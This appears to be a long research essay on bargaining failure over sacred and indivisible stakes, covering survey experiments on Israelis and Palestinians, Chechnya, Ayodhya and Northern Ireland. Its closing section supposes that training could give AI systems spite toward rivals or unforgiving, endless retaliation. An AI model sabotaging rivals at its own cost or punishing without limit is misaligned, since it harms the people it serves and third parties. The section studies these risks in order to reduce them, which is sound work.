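Communities differ in what they hold sacred. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about trade in organs, votes, adoption rights and other things that Americans can't legally sell. The idea of such trade outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists, but barely annoyed libertarians. A negotiator therefore can't judge how great a loss a concession would be from the thing in dispute alone, and has to know who is being asked to give it up.

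### Peace offers to Israelis and Palestinians

Most experiments of this kind used students and invented dilemmas. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) instead surveyed people living through a violent dispute: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

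Everyone in the experiments opposed the concessions described to them. Some rejected any trade of the disputed thing for peace, however great the benefit to their people. Ginges and colleagues called these respondents "moral absolutists". Among the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists who held that Jews may never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 percent treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel as sacred. More than 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

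Each group took part in two experiments about deals that would create a Palestinian state beside Israel. The researchers randomly gave a third of the participants a basic deal, which was a taboo trade-off for absolutists. Another third saw the same deal with an added incentive. The rest saw the basic deal plus a concession by the other side on one of its own sacred values, worded to offer no material benefit.

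| Respondents | Concession by their own side | Added incentive | Symbolic concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognize the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
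| Settlers | Give up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognize the refugees' right of return as legitimate, without taking any in | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
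| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognizes the right of return as legitimate |

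When offered incentives, people who disliked a concession but didn't hold the matter sacred became less angry and less inclined to support violence against the deal, while absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. This pattern appeared in all the experiments with students and settlers, and absolutist refugees reacted the same way.

In two of the experiments, the incentive was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money. A treaty is supposed to bring peace anyway, so these versions mostly stated a benefit that the basic deal already implied. In Fearon's model, a bargaining zone exists only because of that benefit, yet stating it made absolutists more hostile.

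Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. All three groups of absolutists were less outraged when the other side also gave up something sacred. Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that refugees would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three-quarters.

If these reactions are changes in the cost of consent, a payment can destroy a bargain. Suppose A's cost of consent is 0.15, so the zone runs from 0.65 to 0.70. An outsider then offers A a payment worth 0.05 if it signs. If A's cost of consent stays the same, A will settle for 0.60 and the zone doubles in width. If the offer insults A enough to raise that cost to 0.27, A needs 0.5 + 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.72, and the zone disappears. A payment widens the zone only if it is worth more than the rise it causes in the cost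 of consent.

A symbolic concession can open a bargaining zone without giving A any more land. If an apology by B lowered A's cost of consent from 0.25 to 0.10, A's minimum would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. But B may find apologizing painful. If the apology raised B's cost of consent from 0 to 0.05, the most B would let A have would fall from 0.70 to 0.65, leaving a zone of 0.05. If it raised that cost by more than 0.10, there would be no zone.

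The wording of the deals suggests that both peoples might find a deal easier to bear if each gave up something sacred. In one version, settlers gave up nearly all of the West Bank and Palestinians gave up the right of return. In another, refugees gave up the right of return and Israel gave up its sacred right to the West Bank. The two versions describe almost the same treaty, and absolutists on each side disliked it less than a deal in which only their side gave up something sacred.

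Getting both concessions at once may be harder, because each side may want the other to go first. Ginges and colleagues quote interviews from 2006 with Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, and Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general. Hamad accepted in principle a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders, but wanted an Israeli apology for 1948 before negotiating over the right of return. Ben Israel said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state.

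### How far to trust these results

The deals were hypothetical, and nobody had to accept or reject one. The researchers measured anger, disgust and attitudes to violence, and some questions about violence asked people to predict what their own group would support. A person may be furious about a treaty but still vote for it. The experiments therefore show whether people become more or less averse to accepting a deal, but not how strong that aversion is compared with their aversion to war.

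Ginges and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted and so halve the p-value of a result in that direction. Most of their results are strong enough that this doesn't matter. The weakest is the effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' support for violence, with a one-tailed p-value of about 0.06. A two-tailed test would give about 0.12, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

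The researchers assigned the deals at random but could not do the same with sacred values, so absolutists may differ from other people in ways that explain their reactions, such as greater distrust of foreign donors. In a later article, *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013), two of whom worked on the earlier study, write that incentives to give up the right of return had backfired even among people who did not class it as sacred. This makes the contrast between the two groups less clear.

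Symbolic concessions might work by making the other side seem more trustworthy, which would ease a commitment problem without changing how much people lose by consenting. Ginges and colleagues checked whether the concessions made people more confident that the parties would carry out the deal, and found no sign that they did. However, Sheikh and colleagues describe a separate study in which Israelis were most willing to vote for a deal when both peoples liked it or both disliked it, apparently because they thought a balanced deal was easier to carry out. Symbolic concessions may work partly by building trust and partly by making consent less of a loss.

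Other studies have also found that material offers backfire. Sheikh and colleagues list results from Iran on the nuclear program, from Indonesia on Islamic law, and from India on Kashmir and the disputed Babri mosque. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2009) found that some Iranians treated the nuclear program as sacred and disapproved more of deals to end it when the deals included money. That sample was small, and the questions didn't clearly separate nuclear energy from nuclear weapons. Many of the studies also come from overlapping teams. According to E-International Relations, Atran and Ginges worked with colleagues on research in Palestine, Israel, Iran, India, Indonesia and Afghanistan. The range of countries makes it less likely that the effect is limited to one conflict, but replication by unconnected researchers would be stronger evidence.

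### Whether sacred values give way under pressure

Other psychologists suspect that many sacred values are less firm than their holders claim. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, point out that most of the evidence comes from situations where people give up little by standing on principle. They argue that people must become less deferential to sacred values as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. A government that calls human life priceless, for example, still has to decide how much to spend on road safety.

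A negotiation exercise in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) supports this view. In it, 212 business students bargained in pairs over a forest. One student in each pair represented a logging company that owned the right to cut four groves, and the other represented the Dakota Tribe, to whom the land was sacred. They negotiated how many groves to cut, how to cut them and how many educational facilities the company would provide. Before the talks, some students wrote a passionate statement of the principles at stake, while others wrote only about how they would approach the negotiation.

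The researchers also varied how likely each side thought it was to lose in court if the talks failed. When each side believed it had a 25 percent chance of losing, 21 percent of the pairs that had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4 percent of the other pairs. When each believed it had a 75 percent chance of losing, none of the pairs that had written about principles failed to agree and 8 percent of the others did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

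Every pair of students could have reached a deal that was better than court for both sides by their own scoring sheets. If the company cut all four groves by the gentler method and built four facilities, it would earn $2.2 million, compared with $1 million for the better of its two court prospects. The tribe would lose 320 points, compared with at least 1,000 in court. The students who failed to agree had therefore missed or refused such a deal.

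Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that some values are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people treat them as sacred only when their circumstances allow it. A finite cost of consent would produce this pattern. If each side's cost of consent is 0.15 and its cost of fighting is 0.1, there is no bargaining zone. If the cost of fighting rises to 0.3, the zone has a width of 0.3, although nobody is less attached to the forest. The same people can therefore be sincere both in refusing a deal one year and in signing one in another.

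The exercise is weak evidence about real believers. The students were playing roles, and each percentage comes from only about 25 pairs, so the main result compares roughly five failures with one. Also, a tribe that expected to lose in court could save some trees by conceding others, so it was weighing sacred land against other sacred land, not simply against money. Tenbrunsel and colleagues recognize this when they suggest that a bad alternative may threaten a value more than a concession would.

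People find trade-offs between two sacred values much easier to accept. Tetlock (2003) summarizes research showing that people often go along with a violation of a sacred value once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic choice. A leader who asks for half the forest may fail if they offer a subsidy in return but succeed if they ask for it to save the community's children. Sloman reports Atran's related suggestion to separate sacred values in time, so that people who value both peace and justice pursue peace now and justice later.

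Sheikh and colleagues argue that material pressure does not easily overcome sacred values. People have burned themselves alive and risked their families' lives for "nation", "democracy" or "god". In their survey of 1,200 Palestinians, 78 percent said Palestinians should never compromise on the right of return, whatever the benefits or losses. The researchers reminded some respondents that Israelis rejected this right and others that Palestinians strongly supported it. Neither reminder noticeably changed the proportion who held it sacred.

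The same survey gives a reason to doubt that "sacred" means infinitely important. Large majorities also refused any compromise on Jerusalem, on Palestinian airspace and borders, on protecting the family and on fairness to others. Nobody can give infinite weight to all of these when they conflict. When Sheikh and colleagues asked people to rank eight values, they ranked the values they held sacred, on average, only half a place above the others. A person may therefore refuse money for each sacred value and still be willing to exchange one for another.

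The loss people feel when they compromise on a sacred value can also shrink without any negotiation. In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) ran seven studies with 2,785 participants on what happens when people see others use a sacred value for their own gain, as when a company advertises its patriotism to sell more goods. Observers afterwards held the value less sacred, and in one study they were less resistant to trading it. Ruttan and Nordgren suggest that this use of a value seems normal and so doesn't provoke the outrage that would lead people to defend it. The wild-land community might angrily reject an offer to buy the forest, yet care less about its holiness after years of seeing it used to sell souvenirs.

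Political language can make compromise harder. Sloman describes an experiment by Morgan Marietta in which students read arguments about issues such as gun ownership and the death penalty, some appealing to absolute principles and others to consequences. The appeals to absolute principles didn't change students' opinions, but they made students more likely to think the issue was too important for ordinary democratic bargaining. In the model's terms, these appeals raised the cost of consent. *The Cost of Conviction*, a 2026 conference abstract by Sloman, likewise reports, without giving figures, that thinking in terms of sacred values makes people less willing to compromise, quicker to feel outrage and readier to act.

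Leaders may deliberately use language to make a compromise harder for their public to accept. According to Sloman, Iran's leaders campaigned to persuade the public that having nuclear weapons was a sacred value rooted in the country's right to autonomy. A government that succeeds can truthfully tell foreign negotiators that its people would never forgive a concession. It may get better terms, but it may also be unable to accept a good offer later.

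People have refused small real payments just as they refused hypothetical ones. Ryan offered his subjects extra money if they would let him donate to a lobby group that opposed their views, and few of those with strong moral convictions accepted. This shows that people will forgo a little money for a principle, but not what they would do if refusal meant war.

### Compromises that people ought to refuse

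In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that people should refuse some political compromises whatever the consequences. He accepts most compromises, including many that leave injustices in place for the sake of peace, but rejects "rotten" ones, which he defines as agreements to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the bargain over slavery in the United States Constitution.

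Bargaining theory tends to obscure what is wrong with such agreements because it considers only the parties who negotiate them. A treaty that allows slavery may be a Pareto improvement for the two governments that sign it and a disaster for the people they enslave. If the wild-land community handed over a village to forced labor in exchange for a peaceful border, both communities might prefer the deal to war, but the villagers would have no say in it.

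Margalit's rule assigns an infinite cost to accepting certain terms and no cost to accepting the rest. It eliminates the bargaining zone only if every settlement there is rotten. Suppose A could not give up more than 0.35 of the island without abandoning villages to forced labor. A would then refuse any share below 0.65, but with p at 0.6 and both costs at 0.1, the two sides could still settle on a share for A between 0.65 and 0.70. If the temple-builders meant to use forced labor on any land they received, every division would be rotten and A would have to refuse them all.

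One objection is that refusing to compromise may do nothing for the victims. If the free American states had refused to join a union with the slave states, slavery might have lasted longer in a separate country where they had no influence. An absolute rule against compromise with inhuman regimes forbids it even when it would leave the victims better off. The rule also requires deciding which regimes are inhuman, and each side in a bitter conflict tends to see the other as cruel. If both apply the rule, they may reject a treaty that would have harmed nobody.

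Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic's argument about blank checks counts against any unconditional rule, though they add that moral absolutes may be essential for holding a society together. Sloman prefers to discuss most political questions in terms of consequences, because opponents often want the same results, such as fewer murders. But he thinks a good citizen must hold some values sacred, such as not harming others.

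A party can also refuse to sign a rotten compromise without choosing to fight. If it can leave its neighbor alone, it loses little by refusing and avoids taking part in cruelty. The objection about consequences is stronger if refusal leads to a war in which the victims would be among the first to die.

### Unforgivingness

People who refuse a compromise on principle don't necessarily want to hurt anyone, whereas Clifton's unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept second best. Unlike a spiteful agent, though, it doesn't want to harm an opponent who gives it what it wants.

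A settlement is still possible when only one party is unforgiving. If A insists on exactly 0.65 of the island, an ordinary B will agree, because B prefers any share for A below 0.70 to war. But the two cannot settle if B is also unforgiving and insists that A take exactly 0.55. Clifton points out that they will then act as though they had committed themselves to incompatible demands, although neither chose to. Advice about making commitments more carefully would therefore not help them.

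Even these two might prefer a lottery to endless punishment, although Clifton doesn't consider this. If each agent values its preferred settlement at 1 and its opponent's at 0, endless punishment is worth more than 0, because an unforgiving agent prefers it to giving in. If punishment is worth 0.2 to both, they would each prefer a fair draw between the two settlements, which is worth 0.5. As with Powell's lottery, they would need a guarantor to hold the loser to the result.

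If v is 0.6 for both agents, each needs at least a 0.6 chance of getting its way, and no lottery can give both of them that. In general, no lottery between the two settlements is acceptable to both agents if their values of v add up to more than 1. At least one agent must then value endless punishment more than half as much as complete success, even after counting its own losses. This supports Clifton's view that such cases are unlikely.

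Something similar does occur among people, however. Sheikh and colleagues report that support for violence can become sacred when people think morality demands it. They cite research in which people who saw violence this way supported it equally no matter how many hostages it might free. Such people may also object to any agreement with the enemy, which makes a deadlock easier to reach. If each side has a v of 0.2 and a cost of consent of 0.35, each needs at least a 0.55 chance in the draw, so no lottery suits both. Neither their unforgivingness nor their dislike of compromise would have ruled out a lottery on its own.

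## How often human conflicts have had indivisible or sacred stakes

Fearon thought that truly indivisible stakes were rare in international politics, because states can usually compensate each other. But the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft has argued that indivisible stakes, along with very long time horizons, may explain a nontrivial share of the violence since the end of the Cold War.

These two views conflict less than they seem to, because the lack of an acceptable bargain can be rare among disputes but fairly common among wars. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 disputes have no mutually acceptable bargain, and that all 20 lead to war. In the other 980 a bargain exists, but the sides fail to reach it in one case out of ten, which leads to another 98 wars. Disputes without a bargain are then 2 percent of all disputes but 17 percent of the wars. Anyone who studies only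 wars will therefore overestimate how often bargains are impossible.

### Homelands and precedents

Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argued that an ethnic dispute is likely to turn violent when a minority demands independence and the state regards the land as indivisible. If either condition is missing, the two sides can make a deal.

In Toft's theory, a group is most likely to demand independence if its members live together in one region and form a majority there. Such a group has the numbers to fight, can appeal to majority rule, and often lives in its historic homeland. Toft thinks a homeland is part of a group's identity and not an object its members could exchange for something else.

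The state's motive is different. A country with many minorities may fight to keep even a region that costs more to run than it brings in, for fear that others will follow if it leaves. The Czechs had no such fear when the Slovaks left Czechoslovakia, because no other group remained that might secede, and the country split peacefully.

Toft tested the part of the theory about minorities on 207 ethnic groups from Minorities at Risk, a dataset that scores each group's rebellion against the state from 0 (none) to 7 (protracted civil war). She used each group's highest score between 1985 and 1998.

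| Where the group lives | Average rebellion score | Groups with no rebellion | Groups in large-scale rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one region, as a majority | 2.78 | 37% | 25% |
| In one region, as a minority | 1.17 | 68% | 10% |
| Scattered across the country | 0.66 | 80% | 5% |
| Mainly in cities | 0.33 | 93% | One group |

Seventy-eight percent of the groups in large-scale rebellion were majorities in their own region. In a second test, on 237 groups, Toft found that living in a perceived homeland added about 0.9 to a group's score, after controlling for whether the group was a local majority and how long it had lived there.

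This is good evidence that geography matters, but Toft did not measure whether anyone thought the land was indivisible. A local majority is also better able to fight, so it would probably rebel more often even if an acceptable bargain always existed.

Her evidence about the state's fears is weaker. If fear of precedent causes wars, groups should rebel more in countries with many regional minorities. The difference she found was 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.53, so it could easily be due to chance. Because 91 percent of the groups in the data lived in countries with at least three such minorities, she had few other groups to compare them with. She also found slightly less violence in regions with valuable resources, which suggests that states weren't fighting mainly for wealth, but that result was only weakly significant.

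### Chechnya and Tatarstan

Toft's case study compares Tatarstan and Chechnya, two republics that wanted more independence from Russia after 1991. Tatarstan signed a treaty with Moscow in February 1994, and Russia sent troops into Chechnya that December.

Tatars were only 48.5 percent of Tatarstan's population, and 68 percent of all Tatars lived outside the republic. Nationalist groups that wanted full independence had a few hundred activists each. Tatarstan's president, Mintimer Shaimiev, had many Russian constituents and bargained over taxes and oil revenue, which the two sides could divide.

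Chechens made up about 70 percent of the people in their homeland. Stalin's government had deported most of them in 1944, and more than a quarter of them died in exile. Their leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, declared independence in 1991 and presented it as the only guarantee that the Chechens would survive as a people. In August 1994 he offered to resign if Russia and other countries recognized Chechnya's independence, so he was willing to give up his office but not independence.

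Russian leaders talked mostly about precedent. President Boris Yeltsin asked parliament to consider the "possible domino effect" of letting Chechnya secede. In his memoirs he recalled that his security council unanimously saw the loss of Chechnya as the start of Russia's collapse.

This makes Chechnya a doubtful example of an indivisible stake, at least on the Russian side. Russia could have given up Chechnya and kept everything else, but it feared that other republics would then demand independence too. Fearon likewise explained Finland's refusal to cede a few islands to Stalin by its fear of further demands. Russia faced a commitment problem, because Chechen independence would have harmed it much less if the other republics could have bound themselves not to follow. Even the Chechens wanted independence partly for safety, and a guarantor they trusted might have provided some of that safety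 in another way, though after 1944 they had little reason to trust one.

The two sides also managed to stop fighting without settling who owned Chechnya. The Moscow Times' *Chechnya Peace From Split Hairs* described negotiators in 1995 as "100 percent unreconciled" on sovereignty, but they agreed that a truce was needed. The Chechens were in a disastrous military position, and the Russian prime minister did not want to fight an election during a war. According to Rosivack's thesis, an armistice in 1996 left Chechnya independent in practice. Both governments tolerated this arrangement for about three years, though neither accepted it as final. In 1999 a Chechen commander invaded neighboring Dagestan, and Russia then invaded Chechnya again.

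Toft objects to the argument that payments can always make up for an indivisible stake. She says it only replaces the question of why people regard some things as indivisible with the question of why they refuse to be paid for them. She points out that Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens all refused such payments. Their refusals show that those particular offers were too small or came from someone they distrusted, but not that every possible offer would have failed.

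### How a stake becomes indivisible

In *To Halve and to Hold* (2003), the political scientist Ron Hassner listed three beliefs that make a place indivisible to the people who want it: that it would lose its value if split, that its boundaries are definite, and that nothing can substitute for it. People often hold all three beliefs about sacred places. For example, worshippers who believe a god was born on a particular spot would not accept a larger plot a mile away.

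An ordinary province may meet none of these conditions at first, but Hassner argued in *The Path to Intractability* (2006) that it can come to meet them as a dispute drags on. Governments build roads and settlements that tie the land to the rest of the country, maps and schoolbooks fix its outline in people's minds, and fewer people can imagine exchanging it for something else. A dispute that was easy to settle at first may therefore be very hard to settle forty years later.

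Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, put more weight on how leaders justify their claims. They choose arguments that will win supporters, but some of these later make it impossible for them to recognize the other side's claim as legitimate. A leader who has told voters that a province is theirs by birthright will find it harder to explain accepting a share of its mining profits than one who demanded the province for its mines. Goddard's main case is Ulster during the struggle over Irish self-rule, and she argues that its indivisibility was "not inevitable".

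The right justification can also make a concession safer. Some of Mikhail Gorbachev's critics thought he should have let the Baltic republics leave the Soviet Union and justified it by saying they had been annexed by force. Toft notes that no other Soviet republic could have used that argument, so letting the Baltic republics leave need not have set a precedent.

Shifts in power may also harden positions. According to *Territorial Gains and Losses*, a dissertation on the psychology of these disputes, a rising state comes to feel entitled to more than it has, while a declining state keeps comparing every offer with what it used to have. Both then see compromise as a loss and demand everything.

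People who believe that a territory is indivisible don't all want to fight for it. *Belief in Territorial Indivisibility and Public Preferences for Dispute Resolution* reports a survey experiment in Japan in which historical ownership strengthened this belief. The firmest believers were much less likely to support bilateral talks and more likely to support confrontation, including military action. Yet even they favored a range of policies. The paper connects this range with the behavior of countries that have no military option and seek international arbitration while still claiming the whole territory. An arbitrator who might award everything to either side offers them much the same gamble as Powell's costless lottery.

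### Indivisibility as a bargaining tactic

A government has a motive to call a territory indivisible when it isn't. Henripin (2014) calls this an "indivisibility claim" in *Intractable Territorial Conflicts and the Strategic Social Construction of Indivisible National Homelands*. Leaders use schools and propaganda to make citizens so attached to a territory that any retreat would be politically ruinous, which strengthens the leaders' negotiating position.

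This is dangerous because both sides may do it. In the cost-of-consent model from the previous section, A still gets a deal if only A's leaders raise their public's cost of consent to 0.15. If B's leaders do the same, A needs at least 0.65 and B concedes no more than 0.55, so no deal is possible.

Henripin studied China's Communist newspapers from 1946 to 2013. After 1949 the government said it had to recover all of China's lost territories. It repeatedly stirred up public feeling about Taiwan and Tibet but said little about Outer Mongolia, which it wanted just as much. Outer Mongolia was under Soviet protection, and Henripin argues that an aroused public might have pushed China's leaders into a very damaging conflict with their main ally. This difference would be hard to explain if the newspapers had simply reflected how sacred each territory was.

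Calling a stake indivisible can sometimes help to keep the peace, because it tells the other side how far it can go. It also makes the historical record harder to interpret. When a government called a province indivisible, historians can't tell from the words alone whether it believed the claim, wanted better terms, or began by bluffing and ended up with a public that believed it.

### Religious and territorial disputes

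Statistical studies avoid some of this difficulty by looking at how disputes ended. In *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, Hensel and Mitchell (2005) examined 191 territorial claims in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001. They expected claims to be harder to settle when the territory had intangible value, for example as a homeland or a sacred site. States were significantly more likely to fight over such territory but, unexpectedly, also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements about it.

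If intangible value usually made land indivisible, there should have been fewer agreements over it. Governments may simply be more active, both militarily and diplomatically, over places their citizens care about.

People can also fight over something that is easy to share. *Claimability in International Relations* (Kikuta 2026) uses records of more than 600,000 exploratory oil and gas wells. Among areas with the same number of wells, luck largely determines which ones contain a giant field. Discovering a giant field in an area that more than one state could claim under international norms raised the likelihood of military conflict by about 12 percentage points, and the effect lasted for decades. Discoveries elsewhere had no comparable effect.

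States can divide oil revenue, so Kikuta offers two explanations for why they might still fight over an oil field. Oil may become a symbol of national wealth, which makes the area seem indivisible. Or the states may have to arm so heavily to protect a divided field that war looks less expensive, as in Powell's account of armed peace. Military capabilities increased after these discoveries, but fuel production and government revenue did not, which is compatible with either explanation. In a case study of two gas fields in the East China Sea, Kikuta gives more weight to the symbolic explanation.

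Religious demands seem to make civil wars harder to settle. *Fighting with Faith* (Svensson 2007) examined every pair of government and rebel group in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard record of armed conflicts, from 1989 to 2003. If either side had made explicitly religious demands, the two were significantly less likely to end their war through a negotiated settlement. Whether the two sides belonged to different religions made no difference. Svensson argued that people who base a demand on a religious tradition come to see the issue as indivisible.

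In *The Intractability of Islamist Insurgencies*, Desirée Nilsson and Svensson (2021) found a similar pattern but explained it differently. Civil wars over Islamist demands were significantly less likely to end than other civil wars, and more likely to restart if they did end. Nilsson and Svensson attribute this to uncertainty about each side's strength, because both the rebels and the government may receive unknown amounts of help from abroad. Such uncertainty can prevent a settlement even when the stake is perfectly divisible.

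The figures alone can't show which explanation is right, since both predict long wars and few settlements, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. Nilsson and Svensson (2026), in *Jihadist Peace*, draw on Afghanistan, Mauritania, Mali and Syria to argue that these wars can be resolved if the rebels and the government disentangle themselves from wider networks. That would make each side's strength easier to judge. It would do much less to bring about a settlement with rebels who believed God forbade one, unless it also convinced them that they would lose.

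### Ayodhya

The dispute at Ayodhya in northern India comes close to meeting all of Hassner's conditions. Many Hindus believe the god Ram was born on the spot where a mosque, the Babri Masjid, had stood since the sixteenth century. In December 1992 a Hindu crowd demolished it, and about 2,000 people died in the riots that followed.

In 2010 the High Court in Allahabad ordered the site divided into three equal parts. It awarded one to the deity Ram, whom Indian law treats as a person able to own property, one to a Hindu religious order, and one to the Sunni Waqf Board, which represented the Muslim side. None of the three had asked for a partition, and all appealed. In the terms of the earlier sections, they preferred a gamble on the whole site to a guaranteed third of it.

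The Supreme Court tried mediation in 2019, without success. That November a five-judge bench unanimously awarded the entire site to the Hindu side for a temple and ordered the government to give the Waqf Board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya. The judges said that the site covered only 1,500 square yards and that dividing it would neither serve either side's interests nor bring lasting peace. They also condemned the destruction of the mosque as a serious violation of the law, and awarded the five acres partly to make up for it.

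The ruling did not set off violence on the scale of 1992. The Waqf Board accepted the five acres, but the All India Muslim Personal Law Board, another leading Muslim body, opposed the ruling and said that no other land could replace a mosque. The court allocated the site without the consent of every claimant, so no one had to agree to give up a holy place.

Muslims are a minority in India and could not have taken the Ayodhya site by force, so they had little choice but to accept a verdict the state could enforce. Their acceptance does not show that they preferred this outcome to every other. The case shows that an outside authority can end a dispute over an indivisible site, but it is much weaker evidence of what two equally strong parties would do without one.

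### Northern Ireland

In Northern Ireland, unionists want the region to remain in the United Kingdom and nationalists want it to join a united Ireland. The region can't fully belong to both states. About 3,500 people died in the conflict between the late 1960s and 1998.

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 kept Northern Ireland undivided and in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority of its people wished. It also committed both governments to bring about a united Ireland if majorities in both parts of the island voted for one. Ireland gave up its constitutional claim to the north. Unionists and nationalists would share power in a regional government, and people born in Northern Ireland could identify as Irish, British or both. In referendums that May, 71 percent of voters in Northern Ireland and 94 percent in the Republic approved the new arrangements.

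This resembles Powell's lottery more than a division of land. One state will hold sovereignty over the whole region, and the parties agreed on a peaceful way to decide which, but the odds depend on future votes rather than military strength. The agreement also made consent easier because it recognized both aims as legitimate and neither side had to renounce its own. The parties shared what they could, such as offices, citizenship and cross-border institutions.

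An agreement reached at Sunningdale in 1973 had already included many of these ideas, among them a power-sharing government and a council linking the two parts of Ireland. It collapsed within months, after a general strike by unionists who opposed it. The territory was just as indivisible in 1998 as in 1973, so indivisibility alone can't explain why the first deal failed and the second survived. Another 24 years of a war that neither side could win had probably changed what each expected from continuing it.

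The agreement also didn't make the two aims compatible. Balcells, Daniels and Kuo, in *Divided by sovereignty claims*, find strikingly similar levels of social polarization in Northern Ireland, Scotland and Catalonia, despite their very different histories. A list of wars leaves out cases like Scotland and Catalonia, where people also disagree about which state should have the whole of a territory but haven't fought a civil war over it in recent decades.

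### What the figures allow

Kikuta's figures on peace between states give a rough ceiling on how often no acceptable bargain exists. They cover 2,519 pairs of states with some realistic prospect of conflict between 1946 and 2001. Military conflict, ranging from threats to war, occurred in 1.6 percent of the observations. Of the remaining observations, 4 percent involved a recorded dispute over matters such as territory.

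That means about 3.9 percent of all observations had a dispute but no military conflict. Even if every military conflict arose from a recorded dispute, the states were not fighting in about 70 percent of the observations with a dispute.

If neither side in a dispute attacks, each presumably prefers the existing situation to war for the time being, even if the dispute remains unsettled. The cases with no acceptable alternative to fighting must therefore lie mostly among the 1.6 percent, or at most about 30 percent of the observations with a dispute. The real number should be much lower, because the 1.6 percent also includes every conflict that began with a bluff, a miscalculation or a promise that nobody trusted.

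The ceiling would be higher if one counted whole disputes, because a dispute that stays peaceful for thirty years and then leads to war counts as peaceful in most observations. A state may also wait to attack until it is stronger. The figures leave out civil conflicts, where the problem may be more common. Toft's data suggest a ceiling of about a quarter over 13 years for the most rebellious kind of ethnic group, counting only groups that already had a grievance or had mobilized.

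Civil wars also last longer than wars between states. Powell cites figures showing that 13 of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted at least three years, while 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five. But a war's length alone doesn't show whether a bargain was possible.

Some rebel groups do seem to fight over indivisible or sacred stakes. *Religionist Rebels & the Sovereignty of the Divine* (Fazal 2018) describes groups, such as the Islamic State, that reject the system of sovereign states and justify their cause almost entirely by religion. They often have unlimited aims and refuse to negotiate with the states they fight. Fazal finds such groups throughout the history of the state system.

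The evidence suggests only that such stakes are uncommon among disputes and possibly present in a noticeable minority of wars. A more exact estimate would require knowing the worst terms each side would have accepted. Both sides have reason to hide those terms, and may not know them until someone makes the offer. Conflicts that look hopeless can also turn out to have an acceptable bargain. Most observers in 1975 would probably have called the Northern Ireland conflict hopeless, but the Good Friday Agreement largely ended it in 1998.

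## What preferences training gives AI systems

People get hatreds and sacred values from their ancestors, upbringing and leaders, whereas AI systems get whatever preferences they have mainly from training. In training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Whether two AI systems could have preferences that leave no mutually acceptable bargain therefore depends partly on which behavior their developers score highly.

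### Scoring systems against their rivals

Training could favor spite if a system's score depends on how its rivals do. Suppose two systems gather fuel on the island and each collects 10 units. One can use 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other's. If the developer scores each system on what it ends up with, this sabotage lowers its score from 10 to 9. If the developer keeps whichever system has more and discards the other, the saboteur wins by 9 to 7. Clifton compares this with evolution, where an animal that harms its competitors can leave a larger share of the next generation even if it also harms itself.

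The pressure weakens as the number of rivals grows, because sabotaging one rival also helps all the others. Suppose the score is a system's own total minus the average total of the rest. Destroying 3 of a rival's units adds 3 to the score if there is one rival, but only 0.3 if there are ten, which is less than the system loses by sabotaging. A system that came to want what this score measures would have a spite level of 1 toward a single rival, and two such systems would have no bargaining zone. With ten rivals, its spite toward each would be 0.1, which would shrink the zone only from 0.20 to 0.16.

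Relative scoring encourages sabotage only if one contestant can affect another's results. Some common methods for training language models compare several answers to the same question and reward the better ones, but one answer can't make another worse. The danger is greater when developers train systems together in a shared market, game or simulated war.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes other ways that training could make a system spiteful. Rivals may offer better terms to a system they believe would enjoy hurting them, so training that rewards good terms may also reward spite. A system that learns by imitating people may copy negotiators who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. It may also copy the common mistake of overestimating how far one side's gain is the other's loss.

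Training could also produce punishments much harsher than deterrence requires. Suppose two systems learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Neither betrays the other during training, so neither carries out the punishment, and its harshness never lowers their scores. After training, one accidental breach could set off endless retaliation. Each system would then behave like Clifton's unforgiving agent, although no developer had rewarded endless conflict.

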